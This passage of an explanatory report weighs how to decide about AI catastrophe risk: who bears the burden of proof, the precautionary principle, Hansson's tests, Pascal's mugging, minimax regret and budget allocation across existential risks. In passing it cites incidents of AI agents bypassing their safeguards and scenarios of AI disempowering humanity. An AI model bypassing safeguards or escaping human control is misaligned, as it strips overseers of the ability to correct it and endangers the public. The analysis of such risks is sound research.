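Nordmann also accuses the philosopher Nick Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures the world in 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out isn't a sufficient reason to take it seriously. His logic is sound, but human-level AI is now a poor example for it. OpenAI's agents already complete some of the company's research tasks unaided, and Bostrom's date is still more than 23 years away. Anyone who decided what to study in 2007 by Nordmann's sense of what was incredible would have started work on AI much too late. Roache (2008), in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, objected at the time that avoiding speculative questions would leave scientific progress without ethical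 guidance.

Whether worrying about future AI takes attention from present harms is a factual question, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues looked for evidence in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than critics' claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on matters like deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which counts against the claim that such talk makes politicians neglect present problems. Public interest in AI ethics has also stayed steady or grown.

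Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the complaint is largely unsupported, although they accept some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Their evidence can't show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction, but it does make it hard to claim that the distraction has been large.

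### The case for putting the burden on those who build

Price starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Six months before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned their managers that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The night before the launch, with temperatures forecast below freezing, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first agreed. Then a NASA official asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?", and the managers overruled their engineers. The seals failed and the crew of seven died.

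Suppose delaying the Challenger launch would have cost $10 million, and losing the shuttle and its crew would have cost the equivalent of $5 billion. NASA should then have waited if the chance of disaster was above 1 in 500. Even without allowing for the cold, its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 per launch, which was high enough to justify a delay. Its managers said they aimed for 1 in 100,000, and at that risk launching was reasonable. Nobody could prove either figure that night, so the decision depended on who had to prove their case. The engineers ended up having to show that the seals would fail, but NASA could have required the managers to show that the seals would hold.

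Price thinks the same asymmetry should apply to AI. If people wrongly dismiss the risk of extinction, the loss will be enormous, so anyone who wants to set that risk aside needs a much stronger case than anyone who wants to discuss it. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for calling such concerns fearmongering without making that case.

Price's rule is hard to fault as a guide to what to discuss and investigate. Research takes few resources compared with the damage a catastrophe would do, so even a very low probability justifies it. But the same probability doesn't justify every response. Price's rule concentrates on the harm from missing a real risk, and the threshold for acting depends just as much on the harm from a false alarm. Stopping AI development on a false alarm would do far more harm than unnecessary research, so it needs a higher probability of catastrophe to justify it.

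Price also suggests a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten our species. He takes it from commercial airlines, which have about one serious accident in every ten million flights. It is unclear whether the limit would apply to each model, each year or the whole century. More seriously, no safety argument about AI could meet it, because the chance of a serious mistake in the argument would be far greater than one in ten million. Developers could therefore never release anything, and the limit would amount to a ban. Price considers the objection that his rule could prohibit almost anything, and answers that the estimates people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but with estimates that high, a much less extreme standard would already justify a good deal of caution.

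The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has a different complaint, about belief. Two of his colleagues accepted that superintelligence is possible in principle, but dismissed every argument that people might build it by 2100 as showing only a logical possibility. They would assume it was out of reach until somebody built it. Häggström compares this to believing that all swans are white until someone produces a black one. An enthusiast could equally insist that superintelligence will arrive by 2100 unless somebody proves there is an insurmountable obstacle. Häggström thinks both moves are cheating, and that people should put the two hypotheses to the same test.

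He is surely right, and his view doesn't commit him to giving each hypothesis a 50% chance, as Nordmann suspects Bostrom of doing. A forecaster can hold both hypotheses to the same test and end up at 5% or 95%. When one of the colleagues compared AI risk to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole, Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments for the collider's safety, but nobody had done anything comparable for AI.

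Concluding that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false is an argument from ignorance, which textbooks usually list as a fallacy. Andone and Lomelí Hernández (2022), in *On Arguments From Ignorance in Policy-Making*, think policy-makers sometimes have to use such arguments as a precaution, and propose four criteria for telling reasonable uses from unreasonable ones. Some uses are reasonable because a lack of evidence can justify an action without justifying a belief. For example, if nobody has inspected a bridge since an earthquake, it makes sense to close it, even though the missing inspection is no reason to believe the bridge will fall.

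### When precaution rules out its own remedies

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule that puts the burden of proof on builders. It has many versions, but roughly, as the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh puts it in a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, decision-makers shouldn't choose a policy that is likely enough to cause a very serious harm.

Critics object that precautionary reasoning can rule out the very precautions it recommends. A government that bans advanced AI might lose the tool that would have stopped a terrible pandemic, or let a more reckless government take the lead. If the possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out an option, it rules out both building AI and banning it, which leaves the government with no options. Munthe calls this "decisional paralysis".

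He answers that any sensible version of precaution has to compare all the options, including doing nothing, and ask which drawbacks are worth accepting. These include the precaution's direct cost, the new risks it creates and the benefits it delays. He also suggests looking for an option that is good enough. If specialised medical AI would provide most of the health benefits of a general system with much less danger, it would be worth giving up quite a lot to avoid the general system. If nothing else would provide those benefits, more risk would be tolerable. With these changes, precaution avoids the paralysis, but it comes close to an ordinary comparison of drawbacks, with some extra weight on avoiding harm.

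Vredenburgh asks how many decisions to judge at once, a problem the amendment doesn't solve. Suppose companies will release 100 advanced models, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government's threshold is 1%. If the government judges each release separately, it will allow them all. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so if it judges the whole series together, it should step in. The principle doesn't specify which to do, and Vredenburgh expects short-sighted politicians to judge one release at a time. One remedy is a risk budget. A 1% limit for the whole series would allow about 0.01% for each release, although somebody would still have to estimate risks that small.

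### Hansson's procedure for mere possibilities

When nobody can put a probability on an outcome, people often argue only from the fact that it could happen. Hansson calls these mere possibility arguments. People use the negative version to oppose an action because it could lead to something bad, and the positive version to support an action because it could lead to something good. The warning about the pistol is a good mere possibility argument because pulling the trigger has no possible benefit to weigh against the danger.

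He worked out two tests for such arguments and later made them part of a procedure with five steps:

1. Search for other mere possibility arguments, especially ones that point the other way.
2. Use science to refute the arguments or make them more specific.
3. Apply two symmetry tests. The test of alternative effects asks whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. The test of alternative causes asks whether the outcome is just as plausible without the action.
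4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. They are more serious if they are new, if they have no limits in space or time, or if they disturb complex systems.
5. Imagine looking back later from each possible outcome, and find a course of action that would be defensible in all of them.

Some people argue that we shouldn't build AI because it could disempower humanity. Others argue against delaying it, since millions of people could die of diseases that AI would have helped cure.

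AI could cause a catastrophe, but it could also prevent one, perhaps by spotting an engineered virus early. Similarly, fast AI progress could save millions of lives, or it could kill millions of people, perhaps by helping someone make such a virus.

Science hasn't refuted either argument, but it can make both more specific. For disempowerment, there are step-by-step arguments, surveys of experts and a few incidents in which agents bypassed their safeguards. For cures, we can roughly estimate how many deaths a delay would cause. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would find treatments that prevent 5% of deaths, a year's delay could lead to three million more deaths. That assumes that AI will find the treatments, that people wouldn't have found them by then anyway, and that delaying AI by a year delays patients' access by a year. The last assumption is doubtful, since drug trials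 would still take years. If each assumption has a 50% chance of being right given the ones before it, the expected number of additional deaths is about 375,000.

Both arguments fail the test of alternative effects if they rest on possibility alone. If AI could either disempower humanity or save it, neither possibility is by itself a better reason than the other. The same is true of a delay that could either cost millions of lives or save them. Anyone defending one of the arguments therefore has to give evidence that the possibility it relies on is more plausible than the opposite one.

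The test of alternative causes gives more varied results. AI can't disempower humanity if nobody builds it, so the argument against building it passes the test as advice to humanity as a whole. It is much weaker as advice to one company if a rival would build the same system a few months later. The argument about cures has a different weakness, because specialised AI or ordinary medical research might find many of them. Hansson objects in a similar way to the claim that nanotechnology deserved support because it could provide cheap desalination. Some other technology might just as well provide it, he argues, so the claim supports research in general and not nanotechnology in particular. People who oppose any delay to general AI need to explain why the cures depend on it.

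Disempowerment meets all three of Hansson's criteria for seriousness. It would be new, worldwide and possibly permanent, and it would disturb nearly every system that people depend on. By contrast, deaths from known diseases are familiar, and a delay to a cure eventually ends. This difference favours caution, but a death from cancer is no less bad because cancer is familiar. The criteria help to decide which unknowns deserve investigation, but not how many lives a precaution is worth.

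The last step is to imagine looking back from 2046. If we had built AI as fast as possible and lost control of it, we could hardly defend having skipped simple precautions after so many warnings. We would also struggle to justify a twenty-year halt to all AI research to people whose children had died of curable diseases, if the danger had turned out to be imaginary. It would be easier to defend continuing with medical AI while requiring developers of the most capable general systems to show evidence of safety, and reviewing the rules every few years. This step relies on judgement more than the others do, so other people may disagree about what is defensible.

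On the numbers above, a year's delay would lose 375,000 lives on average, but it would save more than that if it lowered the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by about 0.005 percentage points. The two sides therefore disagree less about how much the cures matter than about whether a delay would make AI safer at all, and people who want a delay should have to explain what they would do with the extra year.

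### How the default decides the survival-stories debate

Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories require people who are confident of survival to explain what they assume about AI and our institutions. Vredenburgh considers this an advantage.

The choice of default can decide the whole debate if people accept or reject claims one at a time. For example, a committee might accept a claim only if it is at least 80% likely. If it presumes destruction and agrees with the moderate optimist, who gives each of the four ways to survive a 50% chance, it will reject all four and conclude that humanity is doomed. If it presumes survival and uses Carlsmith's numbers, it will reject four of his six steps because they are below 80%, and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Yet the two sets of numbers imply almost the same risk, about 6% and 5% (over different periods).

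A committee would avoid this by multiplying the probabilities and comparing the result with a threshold. If the result were 5% or 6%, the committee would support a measure with a threshold of 1% and reject one with a threshold of 20%, whatever position it started from.

The default can still influence the probabilities, because it affects which possibilities people look for. For example, Vredenburgh notes that even fairly ordinary AI could gradually make governments, armies and markets more fragile until some shock brings them down, much as banks held less and less cash before the financial crisis. The survival stories leave this possibility out and assume that humanity is safe if AI stops improving. Someone who had to prove that we will survive would need to address it too.

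### Where developers already have to show safety

For some uses of AI, the law already puts the burden of proof on the builder. In the United States, a company generally has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell software for reading medical scans. Most companies do so by showing that their product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, which is a lower standard than a new drug has to meet. In California, a company needs a permit before the public can ride in its driverless cars, and the state can take it away, as it did with General Motors' subsidiary Cruise in 2023.

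Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that sell AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring must have it checked against the law's requirements before they put it on the market. In most cases they do the checking themselves. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a lighter burden. The AI Act requires them to test their models, assess and reduce the largest risks, and report serious incidents. After vetoing the stricter bill, Newsom signed a California law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. China does require companies to complete a security assessment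 before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, but the assessment is largely about what the chatbot says.

The difference exists partly because regulators know what a driverless car is supposed to do and can count its crashes. A general-purpose model can write a poem in one conversation and help design a virus in the next, so it is much harder to specify what its developer would have to prove.

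## Deciding when the probability is small, disputed or unknown

People who can't agree on the probability of a catastrophe still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Most start from expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people comes to 0.01 × 820 million, or 8.2 million expected deaths. This figure is for comparing options, not predicting the death toll, which in this example would be either 820 million or zero. A treaty that lowered the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 820,000 lives in expectation, so by this rule it would be better than a vaccine certain to save 500,000.

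The usual practical argument for the rule is that someone who follows it over many separate decisions will almost certainly save more lives in total. This argument works well for road safety but less well for the end of civilisation, because there are no repeated cases over which good and bad luck can average out.

### Pascal's mugging

The rule causes problems when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are unlimited. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a much larger sum tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money. The mugger then offers 2,000 times, but Pascal replies that such a large payment is much less likely, and keeps his wallet.

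The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers Pascal happy days of life instead of money. Pascal gives a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise, however generous. He values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, so Pascal can expect 10¹⁸/10¹⁶ = 100 happy days in return for one. He can't find a flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

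Pascal's mistake may have been to give every promise the same probability. If the probability fell at least as fast as the promised reward grew, as it seemed to when the mugger offered money, no offer would be good enough. But it is hard to explain why the probability should keep falling that fast, since someone who could conjure up a quadrillion happy days might find ten quadrillion no harder. Pascal could also have used Hansson's test of alternative effects and asked whether refusing was just as likely to bring him a vast reward. That test would give him a reason to refuse this mugger, but not one who had slightly better evidence.

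### Escaping the mugger, and what it costs

One response is to accept the result. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that for any guaranteed benefit and any tiny probability, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. The drawback is that the donor lets someone die for a bet that might have odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

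Wilkinson thinks our horror at fanaticism is weak evidence against it, because people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. He also argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. For example, someone who rejects it may prefer the safe option even though she knows that learning some irrelevant fact about the distant past would make her prefer the gamble, whatever that fact turned out to be.

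Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would instead treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists some proposed thresholds. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because he thought sensible people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he lets people choose their own threshold within reason. With Monton's threshold, Pascal keeps his wallet, but he would have to hand it over if he put the chance of the mugger keeping his promise at 1 in a quadrillion, which is above the threshold.

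Ignoring outcomes below a threshold probability also makes decisions depend on how finely people describe those outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is far above any plausible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. A better version ignores the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But a government using this version with a 1% threshold would give almost no weight to a 0.9% chance of extinction.

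Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates low objective chances, such as a lottery ticket's, from low degrees of belief that reflect ignorance about the world, and considers a case for rounding down only the latter. This is appealing in Pascal's mugging, where the probability is a guess. But rounding down may be the wrong correction for catastrophes. Ord and colleagues argued that a tiny estimate from shaky reasoning is usually too low, in which case rounding it to zero would add to the error.

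The remaining option is to put a limit on how valuable any outcome can be. Suppose the value of a world with *N* happy people is *N*/(*N* + 10 billion), which never exceeds 1. Larger promises from the mugger then soon stop being more attractive. But the value of one more life depends on how many other people there are. In a world of 10 billion happy people, discovering another 180 billion in a distant galaxy would cut the value of saving a life on Earth by a factor of 100. That seems absurd, since nobody here can affect the galaxy or be affected by it.

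### Why every theory has an unwelcome consequence

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that no theory can avoid all these drawbacks. In its example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. She dies that night after 50,000 swaps, which left her with a probability below 1 in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

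A theory is reckless if it implies that every swap is an improvement and that the final ticket is better than the first. It is timid if it implies that some swap is not worth making, however large the increase in years. A third kind of theory implies that every swap is an improvement but that the first ticket is still better than the last, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

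Beckstead and Thomas have a good argument against timidity, which may sound like common sense. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a golden ticket will come up in a raffle, and that a rescue machine will save 1,000 people if it does. A machine that saved 10,000 people, but had a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999, would surely be better. A machine with the same failure rate that saved 100,000, or 998 if it failed, would be better still. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people, and saves nobody if it fails. If every step was an improvement, this must be better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000. A timid theory can deny that conclusion, even though each step put at most one more life at risk.

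Philosophers still dispute some of the arguments for recklessness. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines the one about distant galaxies, and Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends a related argument about ancient Egypt against objections from Russell and others. But the three-way choice doesn't depend on those arguments. Because of that choice, any replacement for expected value will also give bad answers in some cases, so the mugging alone is a poor reason to abandon expected value for ordinary decisions.

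### How far AI is from the mugger's alley

Price also uses his point that estimates of AI disaster are far from tiny to answer people who compare AI risk to Pascal's mugging. The LEAP panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, if progress is rapid, is 5%, which is 500 trillion times Pascal's figure for the mugger. But a decision depends on how much an action would change the probability, and that change can be very small even when the risk is large.

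A *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's work on tiny probabilities reports her estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. Even without astronomical stakes, counting only people alive today, that would save an expected 82,000 lives at about $12,000 each. This is roughly three times the $3,710 that Wilkinson quotes for saving a child from malaria, but far less than rich countries often spend to prevent a death. Buffon would still have ignored such a small change in probability, though Condorcet would have counted it.

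An individual's contribution is much smaller. A $2,000 donation is 1/500,000 of the $1 billion, so its share of the reduction is 1 in 50 billion. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such a donation to voting, which few people consider a mugging even though one vote rarely decides an election. The comparison is fair when many people's small contributions add up to a worthwhile change. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar concession about seat belts, but denies that it justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff.

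The case for reducing AI risk looks more like Pascal's mugging when it counts everyone who might ever live. With a trillion future people, the same 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk would save an expected 10 million lives, at $100 each. With 10⁴⁰ future people, a project that lowers the risk by 1 in 10²⁰ would be worth more than anything governments now do, even though nobody could tell whether it had lowered the risk at all. A useful check is to repeat the calculation with only the present population. If the project still looks worthwhile, its defenders don't need to settle the argument about fanaticism.

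Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that no outcome can correct an estimate of the probability of doom. In 1662 John Graunt used London's parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before the age of six, and anyone could check his figure against the next year's deaths. If someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at 30%, neither survival nor extinction would show that she was wrong. Cosmos Institute therefore wants people to stop using such numbers in expected-value calculations, and notes that governments fund pandemic preparedness without agreeing on the probability of the next pandemic. But the size of the budget still reflects somebody's guess about how much preparedness is worth. It is more useful to ask how much a decision depends on having a probability estimate.

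### A choice with no agreed probability

Deep uncertainty means that the people involved don't know or can't agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. Suppose a government has to decide whether to prepare for rapid AI progress. Preparing would cost $10 billion and, if progress is rapid, cut the loss from $100 billion to $30 billion. Slow progress would cause no loss.

| | Cost if progress is rapid | Cost if progress is slow | Largest regret |
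|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 10 + 30 = 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 60 |

If the probability of rapid progress is *p*, preparing has an expected cost of 10 + 30*p* and waiting has an expected cost of 100*p*. Preparing has the lower expected cost when *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%, the same threshold given by the formula based on the costs of error. People who put rapid progress at 20% and at 70% can therefore agree to prepare without settling their argument.

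If some of them say 5%, they can try minimax regret, a rule that uses no probabilities. It means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have been. If the government prepares and progress is slow, its regret is the 10 it wasted. If it waits and progress is rapid, it loses 100 when it could have lost 40, so its regret is 60. Under this rule the government prepares, because its largest possible regret is then 10 rather than 60.

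A simpler rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which reviews how economists handle uncertainty about climate change, finds that this rule is often too conservative. Changing the cost of preparing shows why:

| Cost of preparing | Lowest probability of rapid progress at which preparing has the lower expected cost | Minimax regret | Least bad worst case |
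|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | Prepare (10 against 60) | Prepare (40 against 100) |
| 40 | 57% | Wait (40 against 30) | Prepare (70 against 100) |
| 60 | 86% | Wait (60 against 10) | Prepare (90 against 100) |
| 80 | None | Wait (80 against 0) | Wait (110 against 100) |

In the third row, someone who looks only at the worst case will spend 60 whatever happens in order to be 10 better off if progress is rapid. How well the preparation works matters as much as its cost. If spending 10 cut the loss only from 100 to 85, the threshold would rise to 67% and minimax regret would favour waiting.

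Minimax regret switches from preparing to waiting exactly when the threshold passes 50%, because with two options and two possible worlds, the rule always gives the same answer as assuming that each world is equally likely. So a government that adopts the rule because nobody knows the probability of rapid progress acts as if that probability were 50%, and someone with good reasons to put it at 5% can reasonably object.

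Adding an option that nobody will choose can also change what the rule recommends. Suppose the government could subsidise faster AI development, which would bring a net gain of 80 if progress is otherwise slow and a loss of 200 if it is rapid. If progress is slow, preparing now has a regret of 90 and waiting has a regret of 80, because the government missed out on the gain. If progress is rapid, subsidising has a regret of 160, so the rule rules it out. But the largest regret from waiting is 80, the lowest of the three options, so the rule now recommends waiting instead of preparing. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

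### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve more than two possible futures. In robust decision making, a method developed largely at RAND, analysts start with a policy instead of a forecast and look for the futures in which that policy would fail.

A health ministry deciding how many extra medical students to fund might compare funding none, 1,000 a year, and 400 a year with a review every two years. Its analysts would test each policy in several hundred futures that differ in how good AI becomes at diagnosis, what the law allows and how much treatment people want. They would call a policy a failure if the country ended up with at least 10% too many or too few doctors. Suppose funding none fails in 55% of the futures, funding 1,000 fails in 40%, and funding 400 with reviews fails in 15%. The analysts would then look for what the futures in that 15% have in common. If demand for treatment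 jumps before 2032 in nearly all of them, the ministry could add a plan to recruit doctors from abroad and run the test again.

The method doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each future is. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy for this reason, comparing policies across competing models of the economy and climate. Allowing for the possibility that any one model is wrong favoured faster cuts in emissions.

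The method takes a lot of work. The ministry needs models it partly trusts, a wide range of futures and a definition of failure. The 15% is a share of the futures its analysts chose to test, not a probability, and it would have been higher if they had included more futures with a jump in demand. If every policy fails in some future, the ministry still has to decide which failure worries it most, and that depends partly on how likely each one is.

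### Belief and plausibility

A single probability can hide how much someone doesn't know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. As many as four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you judged only by the sides you had seen, you would say the probability was 1/3.

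Lohn suggests writing an expert's view of a catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: the strength of the evidence for it, the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. To get them, policymakers only need to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, in addition to the usual question about probability.

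The answers could change how we understand old disagreements. In Rosenberg and colleagues' eight-week project, the sceptics put the risk at about 0.1% and the concerned group at about 25%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn points out that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics might have substantial evidence against it (49.95%) and the concerned group almost none (0.15%), with ignorance making up nearly all the rest. They would then agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked either group for these figures, so this is only a possibility.

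It also depends on how Lohn turns the three numbers into a probability. Lohn divides the supporting evidence by all the evidence and leaves out the ignorance, which gives the concerned group 0.0005/0.002, or 25%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would be just as natural and would give almost 50%. When ignorance is as high as 99.8%, the choice of formula affects the probability more than the evidence does.

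Combining experts' judgments requires more choices. If one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, the combined result depends on how we interpret the remaining 85% and 80% and how we handle conflict between the experts.

| What the rest means | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
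| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

In the first row, there is no evidence against a catastrophe, so Belief is the chance that at least one expert's evidence is good, 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32. In the other two rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief is 0.03/0.71. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

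Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is rarely true of people who have read the same papers about AI. When the evidence is not independent, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging. Lohn admits that it is an important shortcoming to have several rules that give such different results, and that experts have had less practice judging Belief than probability.

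In the example of preparing for rapid progress, the threshold was 14%. The government should probably prepare if Belief in rapid progress is above that, and probably wait if even its Plausibility is below it. The threshold lies between the Belief of 3% and the Plausibility of 32%, so these numbers don't settle the decision, and it may be worth gathering more evidence first. Lohn warns that the two numbers aren't always limits on the probability, so this is a rough guide at best.

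### The value of waiting

Waiting for evidence has option value when it lets people avoid a cost that may prove unnecessary. Suppose the government thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. Preparing now has an expected cost of 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16, and never preparing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the government waits a year, it will learn whether progress is rapid and can prepare only if it needs to. Late preparation is less effective and reduces the loss only to 50. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × (10 + 50) = 12, which is 4 less than preparing now, so the option to wait is worth 4.

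The advantage of waiting depends on three conditions that people who recommend it don't always mention. First, the probability has to be fairly low, because above one in three it is cheaper to prepare at once. Second, late preparation has to reduce the loss enough. If it cut the loss only to 80, waiting would cost 18, compared with 16 for preparing now. Third, the government has to notice in time. If it missed the signs of rapid progress half the time, waiting would cost 16, the same as preparing now.

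A small reversible step can be better than either choice. Suppose the government spends 2 now on hiring specialists and drafting emergency laws, and late preparation then cuts the loss to 35. The expected cost is 2 + 0.2 × (10 + 35) = 11. Cosmos Institute recommends a similar strategy without using probabilities. It favors funding several approaches at once, starting with the cheapest reversible measures, and demanding visible results before spending more.

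Irreversible steps deserve more caution than reversible ones. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous, but one that waits a year can still publish them if the model turns out to be safe. But waiting can have irreversible effects too. A government that lets its best AI specialists leave for industry may be unable to hire them back in an emergency.

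### Which policies depend on the timeline

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government staff who can test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. Others fit only particular timelines. Strict safety requirements in the next few years make sense if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to workers makes sense if it isn't.

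For security, they want governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a capability can be dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for changes in employment and wages, but only if the government has already passed the necessary legislation. Better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate, so a ministry that starts when the layoffs do will be too late. This early work serves the same purpose as the small early payment that made waiting worthwhile in the example.

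Sarma and colleagues' third category, support for AI research and infrastructure whatever the timeline, is less convincing. They say this support should continue because research programmes and skilled staff take years to develop, but this assumes that faster AI progress is good. If rapid progress is several times as likely to end in catastrophe as slow progress, as the LEAP panel thinks, then subsidising it is one of the policies that depend most on the forecast. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the supposedly safe investments would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

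Some argue that governments should plan for short timelines because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. The harm from preparing too much is harder to picture because it is spread out. For example, start-ups may be unable to afford to follow rules that large companies can, and useful research may never be done. Taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any precaution, which is a good reason to estimate both kinds of harm, even roughly, as in the table, before claiming that one outweighs the other.

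### Dividing money between risks

A government that has decided to act still has to divide its budget between AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how well people do this. Humanity has to survive every existential risk, and if the risks are independent, its chance of doing so is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose we have a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

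The best way to divide a budget therefore depends on how much each dollar helps and how low the chance of surviving each threat is. Suppose the chances of surviving two threats are 20% and 60%, and the whole budget would raise either by 20 percentage points. Spending everything on the worse threat makes the chance of surviving both 40% × 60% = 24%. Splitting the money evenly gives 30% × 70% = 21%, and spending it all on the other threat gives 20% × 80% = 16%.

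Elga and colleagues asked Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between three threats, and analysed the answers of 2,072 people who passed an attention check. Participants sensibly gave more to threats that money could reduce more, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the threats in terms of survival instead of disaster didn't help. Telling people how many times the budget would multiply their chance of surviving each threat didn't help either, and mostly seemed to confuse them, since 59% of that group failed the attention check.

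The value of reducing one risk to human survival depends on the chance of surviving the others, and this matters more the more dangerous AI is. If the risk from AI is 5% and the risk from pandemics is 1%, lowering either by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by almost the same amount. An official with estimates like these can safely assess projects to reduce each risk separately. But an official who gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving AI and a 90% chance of surviving pandemics should value a one-point reduction in AI risk nine times as much as a one-point reduction in pandemic risk. By her own estimates, splitting the money evenly between the two would be a serious mistake.

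The participants were members of the public, and in the task each extra dollar helped as much as the last. In reality the first few projects usually do the most good, which is a reason to spread the money more evenly than Elga and colleagues' formula implies. They recommend showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each with its estimated effect on total risk, instead of asking them to judge one project at a time.

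## Keeping score and revising the forecast

A government setting its budget in 2027 will rely partly on forecasts about 2040, which nobody can score until then. It can find out much sooner whether events are following one forecast more closely than another, but only if forecasters write down in advance what each forecast implies for the next one to three years. Afterwards, almost any result can look like what they expected.

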